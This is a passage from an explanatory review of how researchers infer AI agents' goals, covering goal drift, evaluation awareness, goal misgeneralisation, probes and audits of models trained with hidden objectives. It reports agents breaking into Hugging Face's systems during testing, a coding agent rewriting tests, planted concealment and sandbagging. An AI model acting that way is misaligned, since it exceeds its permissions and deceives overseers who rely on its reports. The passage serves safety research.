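Drift was harder to prevent when the agent first pursued profit as a means to an end, for up to 64 steps, and then had to return to reducing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, although it was sometimes slow to sell old ones. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. When asked for its goal at the end of runs that also included pressure, GPT-4o mini named the wrong one in a large majority of runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. An agent interviewed at the end of a long task may therefore state a different goal than it would have at the start.

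Text length does not seem to be the main cause of the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one long message that repeated a single token, most of the drift went away. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. They infer that agents copy the pattern of their own past behaviour, but call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. The nonsense test also shows a weakness in the measure, since an agent that could only produce gibberish would get the maximum drift score without having adopted any other goal.

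In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading task with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. With an explicit prompt, all of them showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. Each model then took over from GPT-4o mini, which had drifted during the previous 30 steps. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

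In another test, the researchers replaced the profit goal in the system prompt with the emissions goal after 15 steps. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently continued as before, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before acting usually switched to the new goal. The history in an agent's context can outweigh its current instructions, so a profile measured in an empty conversation may not describe an agent that takes over someone else's unfinished work.

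These results have limits. Every takeover from GPT-4o mini under pressure used the same recorded run. Some agents invested new money correctly but did not sell old holdings, which may be an oversight more than a change of goal. In a second environment, where agents ordered patients in an emergency room queue, nearly all the models recovered after the same kind of takeover. Companies have since released successors to these models.

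### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could distort every measurement described so far. The most direct evidence that it changes a profile is a fairly old study, published by Salecha and colleagues in 2024 and cited by Cook and colleagues. GPT-4 described itself as more extroverted and emotionally stable when the context implied that someone might judge its answers. People do the same on personality tests.

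Cook and colleagues' own experiments add more recent but less direct evidence. In their reasoning, models often recognised the games and referred to published research on them. Phi 4, for example, justified an offer of 40% by noting that people commonly accept offers of 40% to 50%. That finding comes from a different game, in which refusal leaves both players with nothing. The answer looks like textbook recall, so it is weak evidence of whether Phi 4 cares about fairness. Models' reasoning suggested that the currency disguise lowered offers partly by making them less likely to draw on this research. But the disguise also replaced a person with an institution, so the experiments can't show how much of the fall was due to models not recognising the game. Telling the model that the currency problem is a dictator game, and changing nothing else, would help to separate the two effects.

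Menon and colleagues saw remarks about being tested in some of their agents' transcripts. They suggest that awareness of being tested might explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed a user's instruction over a contradictory system prompt, perhaps to demonstrate flexibility. They also suggest that a wish to be helpful might explain it, but they tested neither explanation. In the 12-task experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 once refused to choose between two harmful tasks and called them requests designed to test it, though it would very probably have refused anyway.

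Sorting transcripts by whether the model mentions a test is a poor way to measure how awareness of being tested affects its choices. Strange or harmful options make a model more likely both to mention a test and to refuse, so mentions and refusals would be correlated even if awareness changed nothing. A model can also recognise a test without writing that down. A better design would present the same choice in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one that resembles ordinary use, and separately check how often the model can tell which is which. If the model identifies both versions as tests, equal results don't show that awareness has no effect.

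### What researchers should report

Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their designs in advance and invite others to try to overturn their results. Registration would stop a team from running several formats and publishing the one with the most striking profile. For agents' goals, a usable minimum would be:

- the exact model version, system prompt, temperature and preceding context, and whether the model reasoned before answering
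- the number of repeats, with the raw choices as well as the fitted scores
- results for each option order separately, before any averaging
- at least two response formats, one of which allows "no preference" or a refusal, with the rate of each
- several wordings and, for agents, measurements at the start and end of a long task
- intervals that include the variation between wordings

The last item affects conclusions more than it may seem to. Suppose a model chooses task A in 80%, 75%, 40%, 70% and 65% of trials under five wordings, with 100 trials each. Treating the 500 answers as one sample gives an average of 66% and a 95% interval of 62% to 70%, which suggests a firm preference, but only under these five wordings. If the wordings are treated as a sample of all reasonable ways to ask, the sample size is five and the interval runs from about 47% to 85%. Ten more wordings would probably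 narrow this interval, but another thousand trials with the same five would barely change it.

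## Can a goal be read from behaviour or from a model's internals?

Rewording a question can change a model's answer, so some researchers instead try to infer an agent's goals from its actions, the model's activations, or the logs of its work. This evidence depends less on how the agent describes itself, but the same actions usually fit several goals, and activations are hard to interpret.

### The coin at the end of the level

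CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The agent was not a language model but a small neural network that took only the screen image as input. Its only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

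The trained agent reached the coin reliably. Its goal could have been to reach the coin or just to go right. Both goals led to the same moves on every training level, so its behaviour in training could not show which one it had. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its developers rewarded.

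Moving the coin left open a third possibility, that the agent was heading for the wall. The researchers therefore made a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and kept moving right every time.

| Possible goal | Training levels | Coin moved | Wall it can pass through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | Fits | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |
| Reach the end wall | Fits | Fits | Doesn't fit |
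| Go right | Fits | Fits | Fits |

Inspecting this agent's internals would have been misleading. One part of the network chose the agent's actions, and another estimated how much reward was still to come. That estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to it. A researcher relying on this estimate would have concluded that the agent's goal was to be at the wall, but the agent walked straight through it.

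The agent's score could also mislead, because coins are often on its way and it can get them without trying to. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels, but a program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.5%.

More varied training can prevent the problem. Agents pursued the coin much more often when Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2% of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough. However, developers have to know which features to vary. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training hadn't determined whether colour or shape was the goal, so neither choice was wrong.

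### Many goals for one set of actions

As the coin example shows, the same behaviour can fit more than one goal. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation, and a reward function scores each action in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a policy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out methods for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and found that any given policy is optimal under many different reward functions. In the extreme case, a reward function that gives zero for everything makes every policy optimal.

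Some of this ambiguity is harmless: doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which option the agent prefers. Other ambiguities disappear when researchers watch the agent in new situations, as they did with the coin. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that observers can recover a reward function, up to an added constant, if they see an agent pursue it in sufficiently different environments or with two different degrees of patience. Their proof assumes that the agent chooses somewhat randomly but picks better options more often. Yamin and colleagues made a similar assumption when they inferred how models weighed medical errors.

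*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that, without an assumption about how well an agent pursues its goals, its behaviour can't rule out any goal. The paper treats behaviour as the result of a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions and contains all the agent's skills and biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The paper is about inferring people's preferences, but the mathematics applies to any policy.

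The coding agent that rewrote its tests instead of fixing the bug shows how this works. Each row in this table predicts exactly the same actions:

| What the agent values | How it turns values into actions |
|---|---|
| A working program | Gives up on hard bugs and does something that looks similar |
| Rewriting the tests, and nothing else | Always does what it values most |
| Anything except rewriting the tests | Always does what it values least |
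| Nothing | Rewrites the tests regardless |

More observation can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. The agent's passing through the wall was evidence against the goal "reach the end wall" only because Langosco and colleagues assumed the agent was good at getting what it wanted. An agent that wanted to stop at the wall but always overshot would also have passed through it.

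Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the last three rows, even though they look absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. By this measure the absurd explanations are very simple, because they add almost nothing to the agent's behaviour beyond a short rule such as "whatever it did was what it valued". A realistic account is longer because it also has to describe the agent's typical mistakes. Reversing both the goal and the competence in a sensible explanation also adds very little length, so "wants to help and is good at it" is hardly simpler than "wants to do harm and always gets it backwards". The argument depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann call these results semi-formal.

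They conclude that observers need "normative assumptions", which behaviour alone cannot supply. People routinely make such assumptions about each other. For example, if someone hits their thumb with a hammer and swears, observers assume they were aiming for the nail. These assumptions are less reliable for AI agents, which can solve hard problems and then get stuck rereading the same file. The result doesn't make every explanation equally plausible, but researchers who infer an agent's goal should state how competent they assumed it to be.

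### How hard an agent tries

Researchers can test whether an agent is pursuing any goal before asking which one. In a small grid, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of an agent's path, that it was heading for some square or that it was following a fixed rule with no destination. The probability that it was heading for a square was 99.99% for an agent that went to where the goal used to be, and 7% for one that had memorised a single route and got stuck when the researchers moved its starting point. The method can therefore tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill, but it needs a list of every possible goal, which quickly becomes impractical outside a small grid.

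Everitt and colleagues measure goal-directedness by taking the goal in the prompt as given and estimating how fully the agent uses its abilities to reach it. In one of their four main tasks, the agent takes noisy measurements of several blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall, and stacks the two that seem tallest. To estimate how well the agent could do, the researchers record its errors when its only task is to measure a block. They then simulate 10,000 towers. For each one, they add errors of this kind to the true block heights, pick the two blocks that seem tallest, and calculate the tower's real height.

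With five blocks, a random pair would be 15 cm tall on average, and the tallest pair 17.5 cm. Suppose the simulation shows that an agent could average 17 cm with the measuring skill it has, but its actual towers average 16.5 cm:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) ÷ (within its abilities − random) = (16.5 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.75

An agent with worse measuring skills, whose simulated and actual towers both average 16 cm, would score 1 despite building shorter towers.

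None of the eight models was clearly fully goal-directed on this task, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when the measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a separate test of how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This consistency suggests the score reflects something about the model and not just the task.

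Motivational prompts had a moderate effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash in the measuring task. Telling the model to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, it performed well below what its measuring skill allowed.

The score is accurate only if the agent does its best in the short tests. If it is careless there too, the researchers will underestimate its abilities and overestimate its goal-directedness. The agent must also understand how the parts of the task fit together, or poor planning will look like a lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues found in the logs that models nearly always understood this.

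A high score doesn't establish which goal an agent has. In the training levels, the CoinRun agent would probably have scored close to 1 for reaching the coin, although it was really just moving to the right. A low score is also ambiguous, because developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short or finish quickly, and a model with that goal would take few measurements. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measure only how directed a model is towards the goal in its prompt.

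### Tendencies that can be too strong or too weak

Some of what moves an agent is a tendency that affects how it pursues any goal, such as caution. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, propose a way to measure these tendencies, which they call propensities. More of a capability is always at least as good, but an agent can have too much or too little of a propensity. Their model therefore gives each task an ideal band:

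P(success) = A × σ(a × (θ − lower limit)) × σ(a × (upper limit − θ)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

The agent's propensity is θ, and a sets how sharply the chance of success falls outside the band. The scaling factor A makes success certain in the middle of the band. The researchers increase a when the band is narrow, so that the chance of success is always roughly 50% at the band's limits.

One example offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest average payoff, at $15, compared with $10 for the first and $5 for the third. The ideal band for risk aversion runs from −3 to 1. If *a* starts at 1, an agent with a risk aversion of −1 will choose correctly every time, one at 1 about 54% of the time, and one at 2 only 17% of the time, because it will usually take the safe $10.

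GPT-4.1 estimated the bands for about 250 easy questions on each of four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, seeking company, and answering beyond one's knowledge. The researchers then gave 12 models system prompts that pushed each propensity up or down in seven steps. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, the measured value had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the prompted level. Sociability was the exception, with only 4 of 12 models reaching that correlation.

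Checking whether the measured profile follows a prompt is a basic test of the measure, but it also shows how easily the profile changes. The values measured without a system prompt are more informative about the models themselves, and they varied considerably. Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 for risk aversion, which means it was strongly drawn to risk, while several other models were close to zero or mildly cautious.

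Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also trained a program to predict which questions a model would get right. Adding propensities to a list of capabilities typically raised accuracy by 0.02 or 0.03, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On six existing benchmarks, the gain was 0.019 when the program predicted results on a benchmark it had not seen, and close to zero otherwise. These small gains are only indirect evidence for the measured values of θ, because the program seems to have received ratings of what each question demanded, not the model's own scores.

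Agents can share a propensity but have different goals. A cautious agent might be trying to make money, protect a patient or finish quickly, and its caution would look similar in each case. A follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), proposes a general set of propensities so that researchers can compare profiles across tasks, but this would bring back the disadvantages of a fixed list.

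### Comparing an agent's moves with its map

Arghal and colleagues examined a model's internal representation of its surroundings to distinguish mistaken beliefs from different goals. Their agent, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, received a whole maze as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal square. The mazes were 7 to 15 squares wide.

They began by comparing the agent's moves with the shortest routes. It made more mistakes in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls. Mirroring or rotating a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the agent wasn't simply favouring one direction as the CoinRun agent did. It also succeeded every time it needed a key to open a door on the way.

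When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the agent picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal slightly less often than in an identical maze with no key (71% against 76%). Langosco and colleagues had seen similar behaviour in an agent trained in mazes with more chests than keys. When keys were plentiful, that agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although it could use only half. Its training rewards explain this habit without any need for associations learned from text.

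They then trained probes, small programs that predict something from a model's activations, to identify what was in each square, such as a wall, the agent or the goal. A probe that could combine activations in complex ways was right about 70% of the time, while one that could only take a weighted sum of them reached 39% in mazes 11 squares wide. The decoded maps usually marked several squares around the true goal as the goal, and they often missed walls.

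The researchers then worked out the shortest route on each decoded map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. If that map reflects what the agent "believed", many of its mistakes came from a poor picture of the maze rather than a different goal. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

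Even a map with the goal in a random place might justify a quarter to a half of the wrong moves, because one or two of the four directions usually lead towards any given square. The decoded map justified 88% of the wrong moves in mazes with few walls but only 37% in the densest ones. Across all moves, it also predicted the agent's actions less well than the real maze did. Arghal and colleagues got a better match by allowing up to ten possible positions for the agent and the goal, but a map with more possible goals will justify more moves whatever the agent believes.

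The probes could recover the map with about 75% accuracy before the model reasoned, but only about 60% afterwards. Meanwhile, a different probe's accuracy at predicting the agent's next move rose from 42% to 66%. The researchers think that as the model reasons, it shifts from representing the maze to representing what to do next. A probe might therefore miss the goal's location because it reads the activations too late.

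Finding information in a model doesn't prove that the model uses it. To test this, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with those from a maze where the agent or the goal was in a different place. The agent's moves changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at the text of the maze or just before the answer. Replacing activations in single layers at the positions they had probed had no effect. The experiment didn't establish that the maps cause the agent's choices, though the two may still be related.

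The probes therefore helped to explain mistakes in pursuing a known goal. The researchers chose that goal and trained the probes to recognise it, so the probes didn't discover it. Researchers would have no labels for training a probe to recognise a goal they didn't expect.

### Emotion probes and preferred tasks

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, compares the model's preferences with its internal states. As in the later tournament for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked the model to complete whichever of two tasks it preferred, and converted its choices into Elo ratings. Anthropic then gave the model each task separately and measured the model's activations just before it answered.

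Researchers build the emotion probes by recording a model's activations while it processes stories about characters who feel a particular emotion. This gives a direction in the activations for each emotion, such as "alarmed" or "content". A high reading means that the model's current activations resemble those produced by the stories about that emotion.

| How Mythos Preview chose between tasks | Emotion that rose most with preference | Emotion that fell most with preference |
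|---|---|---|
| The one it would like to complete | Awestruck (+0.50) | Indifferent (−0.61) |
| The most enjoyable | Awestruck (+0.42) | Indifferent (−0.58) |
| The most helpful | Desperate (+0.48) | Bored (−0.56) |

Across the four Claude models that Anthropic tested, tasks with higher preference ratings also had higher readings for arousal, or emotional intensity, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.43. For valence, which separates pleasant from unpleasant emotions, the correlations ranged from −0.14 to 0.22. Anthropic cites a link between preferences and valence as one reason for slightly more confidence in the model's self-reports, but these results support a link with arousal much better.

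Anthropic's explanation is that the models prefer working on challenging problems and helping people in difficulty, so a preferred task may not be a pleasant one. The readings may also describe someone other than the model, since Anthropic warns that the probes detect emotions in any character, including the user. The tasks that the model ranks as most helpful probably include many from desperate people, which would produce high readings for "desperate" even if the model's own state had not changed.

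These probes have better causal evidence behind them than the maze maps do. Anthropic reports that adding an emotion's direction to a model's activations can shift its preferences and behaviour accordingly. The states therefore influence choices, but knowing the state doesn't show what the model is trying to achieve, since alarm could make an agent help someone or abandon the task.

Probe readings can also change with the wording of a question. According to the LessWrong post *fable and mythos model welfare*, Claude Mythos 5 had higher readings for joy and tranquillity, and lower ones for sadness and fear, when questions began with a greeting from Anthropic's welfare team. If a greeting can change the readings, probing the model's internals doesn't avoid the problems of asking it questions.

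### Reading motives from logs

After a real incident, investigators have only a record of what the agents did and wrote, without the mazes or matched pairs of tasks used in experiments. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and reported in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

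Logs of an agent's behaviour can support a conclusion about its goal. An agent whose goal is to get the answers should search for them and use any it finds, while one whose goal is to understand the scorer should spend its effort on how the scoring works. But an agent might try to understand the scorer in order to get a higher score, complete the assigned task properly, or find out what the task was. The reasons agents write down help to distinguish these explanations but aren't decisive. Freedman and Toni found that the reason a model gives for a choice is often not the one that best predicts it.

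*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) criticises much research of this kind. It compares studies of AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. It argues that the ape researchers were too quick to attribute human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. When Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of the chimpanzee Nim in 1979, he found that many of Nim's signs imitated what his teachers had just signed. The paper sees the same weaknesses in studies that rely on a few striking transcripts to describe an AI system as wanting or plotting something.

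Reading such language functionally answers part of this objection. "The agent wanted to understand the scorer" can simply mean that the agent would have behaved differently if it had already known how the scorer worked. The objection is stronger when a word like "plotting" suggests a whole human psychology that nobody has tested. Anecdotes are still useful, because one well-documented break-in proves that agents are capable of it. A company needs to know that before anyone has run a controlled study, but a single case can't establish how often break-ins happen or why.

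METR's interpretation could be tested in a sealed copy of the environment. Following Ward and colleagues' definition of intention, researchers could guarantee the outcome that the agent was supposedly after and see whether it still acts the same way. They could fully explain the scoring to one group of agents, give a second group the answers, and give a third group neither. If METR is right, the explanation should prevent most of the break-ins and the answers should prevent far fewer. If both prevented break-ins equally well, the agents were more likely after a high score by any available route.

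## Do agents report goals that researchers know they have?

METR gave a plausible reason for the attack on Hugging Face, but had no record of the agents' true goal to compare that reason with. Interviews, choice tests and probes have the same problem. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a goal in a model, then checking whether the model or an outside investigator can name that goal. They call such a model a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists breed for experiments.

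Researchers plant a goal by fine-tuning an existing model, which means continuing its training on a small set of new examples. To make a model favor risky options, they use examples that show it choosing gambles but never describe this preference. They then test the model on new choices to check that it has learned the preference. In a separate conversation that doesn't include those choices, they ask the model about its attitude to risk. They also ask the original model the same question, because if it gives the same answer, the planted goal can't be the reason.

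### Describing a planted tendency

Betley and colleagues used this design in *Tell Me About Yourself* (January 2025), planting broad tendencies such as seeking or avoiding risk. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which the researchers asked a model to describe its "predisposition when deciding between two lotteries", and it answered "Risk-seeking". In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues describe the models' reports as significantly accurate.

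The models couldn't have copied these descriptions from their training examples. Plunkett and colleagues see two remaining explanations. The models may have had some access to their own tendencies, or training on risky choices may also have taught them to call themselves risk-seeking. The second could happen if fine-tuning moved the Assistant towards the character of a gambler, who would both take risks and describe themselves as risk-seeking.

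In a follow-up experiment, researchers made a model take risks using only a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to its activations. The model could still report its tendency to take risks. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes this as evidence of an introspective mechanism. But if the vector represents the idea of risk, it could separately change the model's choices and what the model says about itself, without the model observing anything about itself.

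Models' self-descriptions can also fail to match their behaviour. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), steering models to describe themselves as risk-takers affected their choices no more than a control did in any of 40 tests. Steering based on the models' own choices changed their behaviour in all 16 tests but had little effect on their self-descriptions. However, only 7% of that change in behaviour carried over to a second task, so the steering may have changed a task-specific habit rather than a general liking for risk.

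### Stating the weights behind a choice

A model has a fair chance of guessing a label like "risk-seeking", so Plunkett and colleagues asked models for numbers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each with one type of decision. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100, and the character took the option with the higher weighted total. The training data included 50 choices per character but not the weights.

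The researchers used 50 new choices per character to estimate the weights the models had learned. These estimates correlated with the planted weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. In separate conversations, the models stated how heavily they would weigh each attribute.

An invented example shows how the comparison works:

| Attribute of the condo | Planted weight | Weight estimated from choices | Weight the model states |
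|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | −60 | −40 | +60 |
| Ceiling height | +80 | +80 | +60 |
| Natural light | +20 | +20 | +50 |
| Quiet | −80 | −80 | −20 |
| Walkability | +40 | +20 | 0 |

The fair comparison is between the last two columns, since a model can only be expected to report the weights it actually uses. The average is 0 for the estimated weights and 30 for the stated ones. For each attribute, we take the distance of each number from its column's average and multiply the two distances. These products add up to 5,000, while the squared distances add up to 15,200 and 5,600:

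r = 5,000 ÷ √(15,200 × 5,600) ≈ 0.54

Plunkett and colleagues found the same correlation for GPT-4o across all 500 attributes. A model with this correlation can still report some of its preferences backwards. If two condos differ only in floor area, the invented model picks the smaller one, though its reported weights favor the larger. It also overstates its weights by 30 points on average, which the correlation does not measure.

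| Correlation between stated weights and weights estimated from choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weights, as guessed by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Planted weights, stated by the fine-tuned model | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Planted weights, after training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Unplanted weights, before training in self-report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Unplanted weights, after training in self-report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

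The original models' guesses were close to useless, so common sense can't explain the fine-tuned models' success. To train self-report, Plunkett and colleagues gave the models the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The resulting correlations are close to the highest the researchers know of for people, about 0.80.

They also tested 100 new characters with no planted weights, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal. Training in self-report improved the models' accuracy here too, which suggests that it taught them more than a list of answers. But this test is less convincing than the first because it lacks random weights. A model that uses common sense to choose Valjean's cereal could also use it to guess the weights behind that choice.

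Studies have given conflicting results on whether a model knows more about itself than other models can tell. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same data. *Strangers to Themselves* found that models not trained to report on themselves gave self-reports with almost nothing specific to each model. Plunkett and colleagues add that a model could predict its own answer by working it out first, which wouldn't show why it gives that answer.

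Training a model to predict its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, one Llama model partly described how it had behaved before this training. Researchers therefore need to measure a model's choices again after the training, or they will mistake a description of its old behaviour for an accurate description of its current behaviour.

### Investigators who don't know the answer

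A model might also have learned to hide its goal. To study this case, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit the systematic errors of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, March 2025). Reward models are programs that developers often use in training to score a language model's answers in place of human judges.

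*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. Some of the evidence came from the model's activations. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams used sparse autoencoders to break these activations down into features that each tend to respond to one idea, then inspected the active features. Researchers in the study also questioned the model outside its usual role, by having it write the user's next message or continue plain text. In those formats, a model may reveal things it has learned not to say as the Assistant.

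The teams could not be told the objective, because someone who already knows it can see almost any odd answer as a clue. Four teams and one model are still too few to estimate how often such investigations succeed.

### Many models and an automated investigator

Human teams can't replay a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. They ran it 16 times on each of 56 models with each set of tools. The models were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that the researchers had trained it not to admit. These behaviours included favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and trying to make users emotionally attached to the model. The investigator made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

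| What the investigator had in addition to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Plain text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| User messages written by the model under test, with a helper model setting them up | 53.2% |
| Openings that the model had to continue, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries and transcripts from an automated testing program, Petri | 30.9% |
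| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The 35.5% for ordinary chat comes mostly from behaviours that the investigator could see in ordinary answers, such as flattery and self-promotion. The models rarely confessed, so the figure doesn't show how often they described themselves correctly. The investigator found one model's concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs. But it rarely noticed that another model praised everything when the user was an Anthropic researcher, because it had no reason to pose as one. When made to write users' messages, that model often invented users from Anthropic, and the investigator then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs with two versions of the model.

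Extra evidence sometimes made the investigator perform worse. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, although in one version of the model they raised the success rate for finding a hidden dislike of AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16.

Many of the 14 behaviours are habits, such as becoming more cheerful as a conversation goes on or inventing citations, though the secret loyalty to Russia is closer to a goal. The benchmark's average success rate is therefore only a rough guide to how well investigators would find goals.

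In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) more directly compared asking models to explain their decisions with examining their internals. They fine-tuned 720 versions of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions based on ten facts, for example about a car for sale. Each version followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. They trained some versions to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. An investigator saw ten decisions, plus the explanations or the output of one tool, and had to predict further decisions.

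Truthful explanations were at least as useful as any tool that examined the model's internals. When explanations were false or missing, the best tools, which estimated how strongly each fact influenced the decision, raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. The truthful versions of the model had been taught their explanations, so the result doesn't show that models are naturally honest or self-aware. The false versions are stronger evidence about interviews, because they show that a model can follow one rule while confidently describing another.

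### Training models to report

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make self-reports more useful by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can attach to a model. They trained it on hundreds of models with known planted behaviours, so that each model would describe its own behaviour when asked. They then attached the adapter to models it had not been trained on.

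In Shenoy and colleagues' comparison on AuditBench, an investigator with this adapter succeeded in 59% of runs, and one with the next-best tool succeeded in 53%. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best tool, so the adapter's lead may be very small. These results suggest that a trained self-report can be about as useful as the best indirect questioning.

The adapter was less successful at revealing the goal behind a model's behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues attached it to a copy of the model that exploited its reward model's errors. This model had 52 planted behaviours, all serving that one objective. Over 100 questions, it reported 16 of the behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it. It never reported that it was trying to get high scores from the reward model. An investigator would have to infer the objective from a partial list of behaviours, which several objectives might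 fit.

The adapter also produces many false reports. Shenoy and colleagues tried it on two models from an earlier game that deliberately did badly on tests, a behaviour called sandbagging. The models claimed some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, but similar models without the behaviour did so in 15.8%. Suppose that one model in ten sandbags. With these rates, only about 19% of such claims would come from a sandbagging model:

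(0.1 × 0.330) ÷ (0.1 × 0.330 + 0.9 × 0.158) ≈ 0.19

A single confession is weak evidence, though a high rate over many answers would be more informative.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested the adapter on seven planted behaviours in another model, Qwen3-14B. The model reported its behaviour correctly between 0% and 100% of the time, depending on the behaviour and how they had trained the model. Where it was never correct, more than 95% of its answers described some other behaviour it didn't have. This is direct evidence for the objection that training a model to report can teach it what to say.

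Two studies give good reasons to doubt the strongest form of this objection, that the reports contain only what the training supplied. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter works on some behaviours that were absent from its training data. They also found that a minimal adapter, attached to a single layer, achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. They infer that the model already contained the information and needed little help to report it. In *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025), models trained to make factual errors and then admit them became more likely to confess hidden objectives in separate sabotage tasks, even though the training didn't mention those objectives.

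Kutsyk and Zieliński instead train a separate adapter for each model, using the data that gave the model its behaviour. This revealed all seven behaviours and roughly halved the false reports. But an auditor needs that data to use this method, and could read it directly instead. The method is most useful when a model has learned something that its data doesn't make obvious, as in one case they report, where a model became broadly harmful after narrow training.

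### Are planted goals a fair test?

Planted goals may be easier to find than goals that arise in ordinary training. A planted goal is usually a single behaviour added at the end of training, using many examples. In some studies, including about half of AuditBench, the model also reads documents that describe its behaviour, so it can repeat what it has read. Plunkett and colleagues' models had no such description to repeat. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours would help as much with natural ones.

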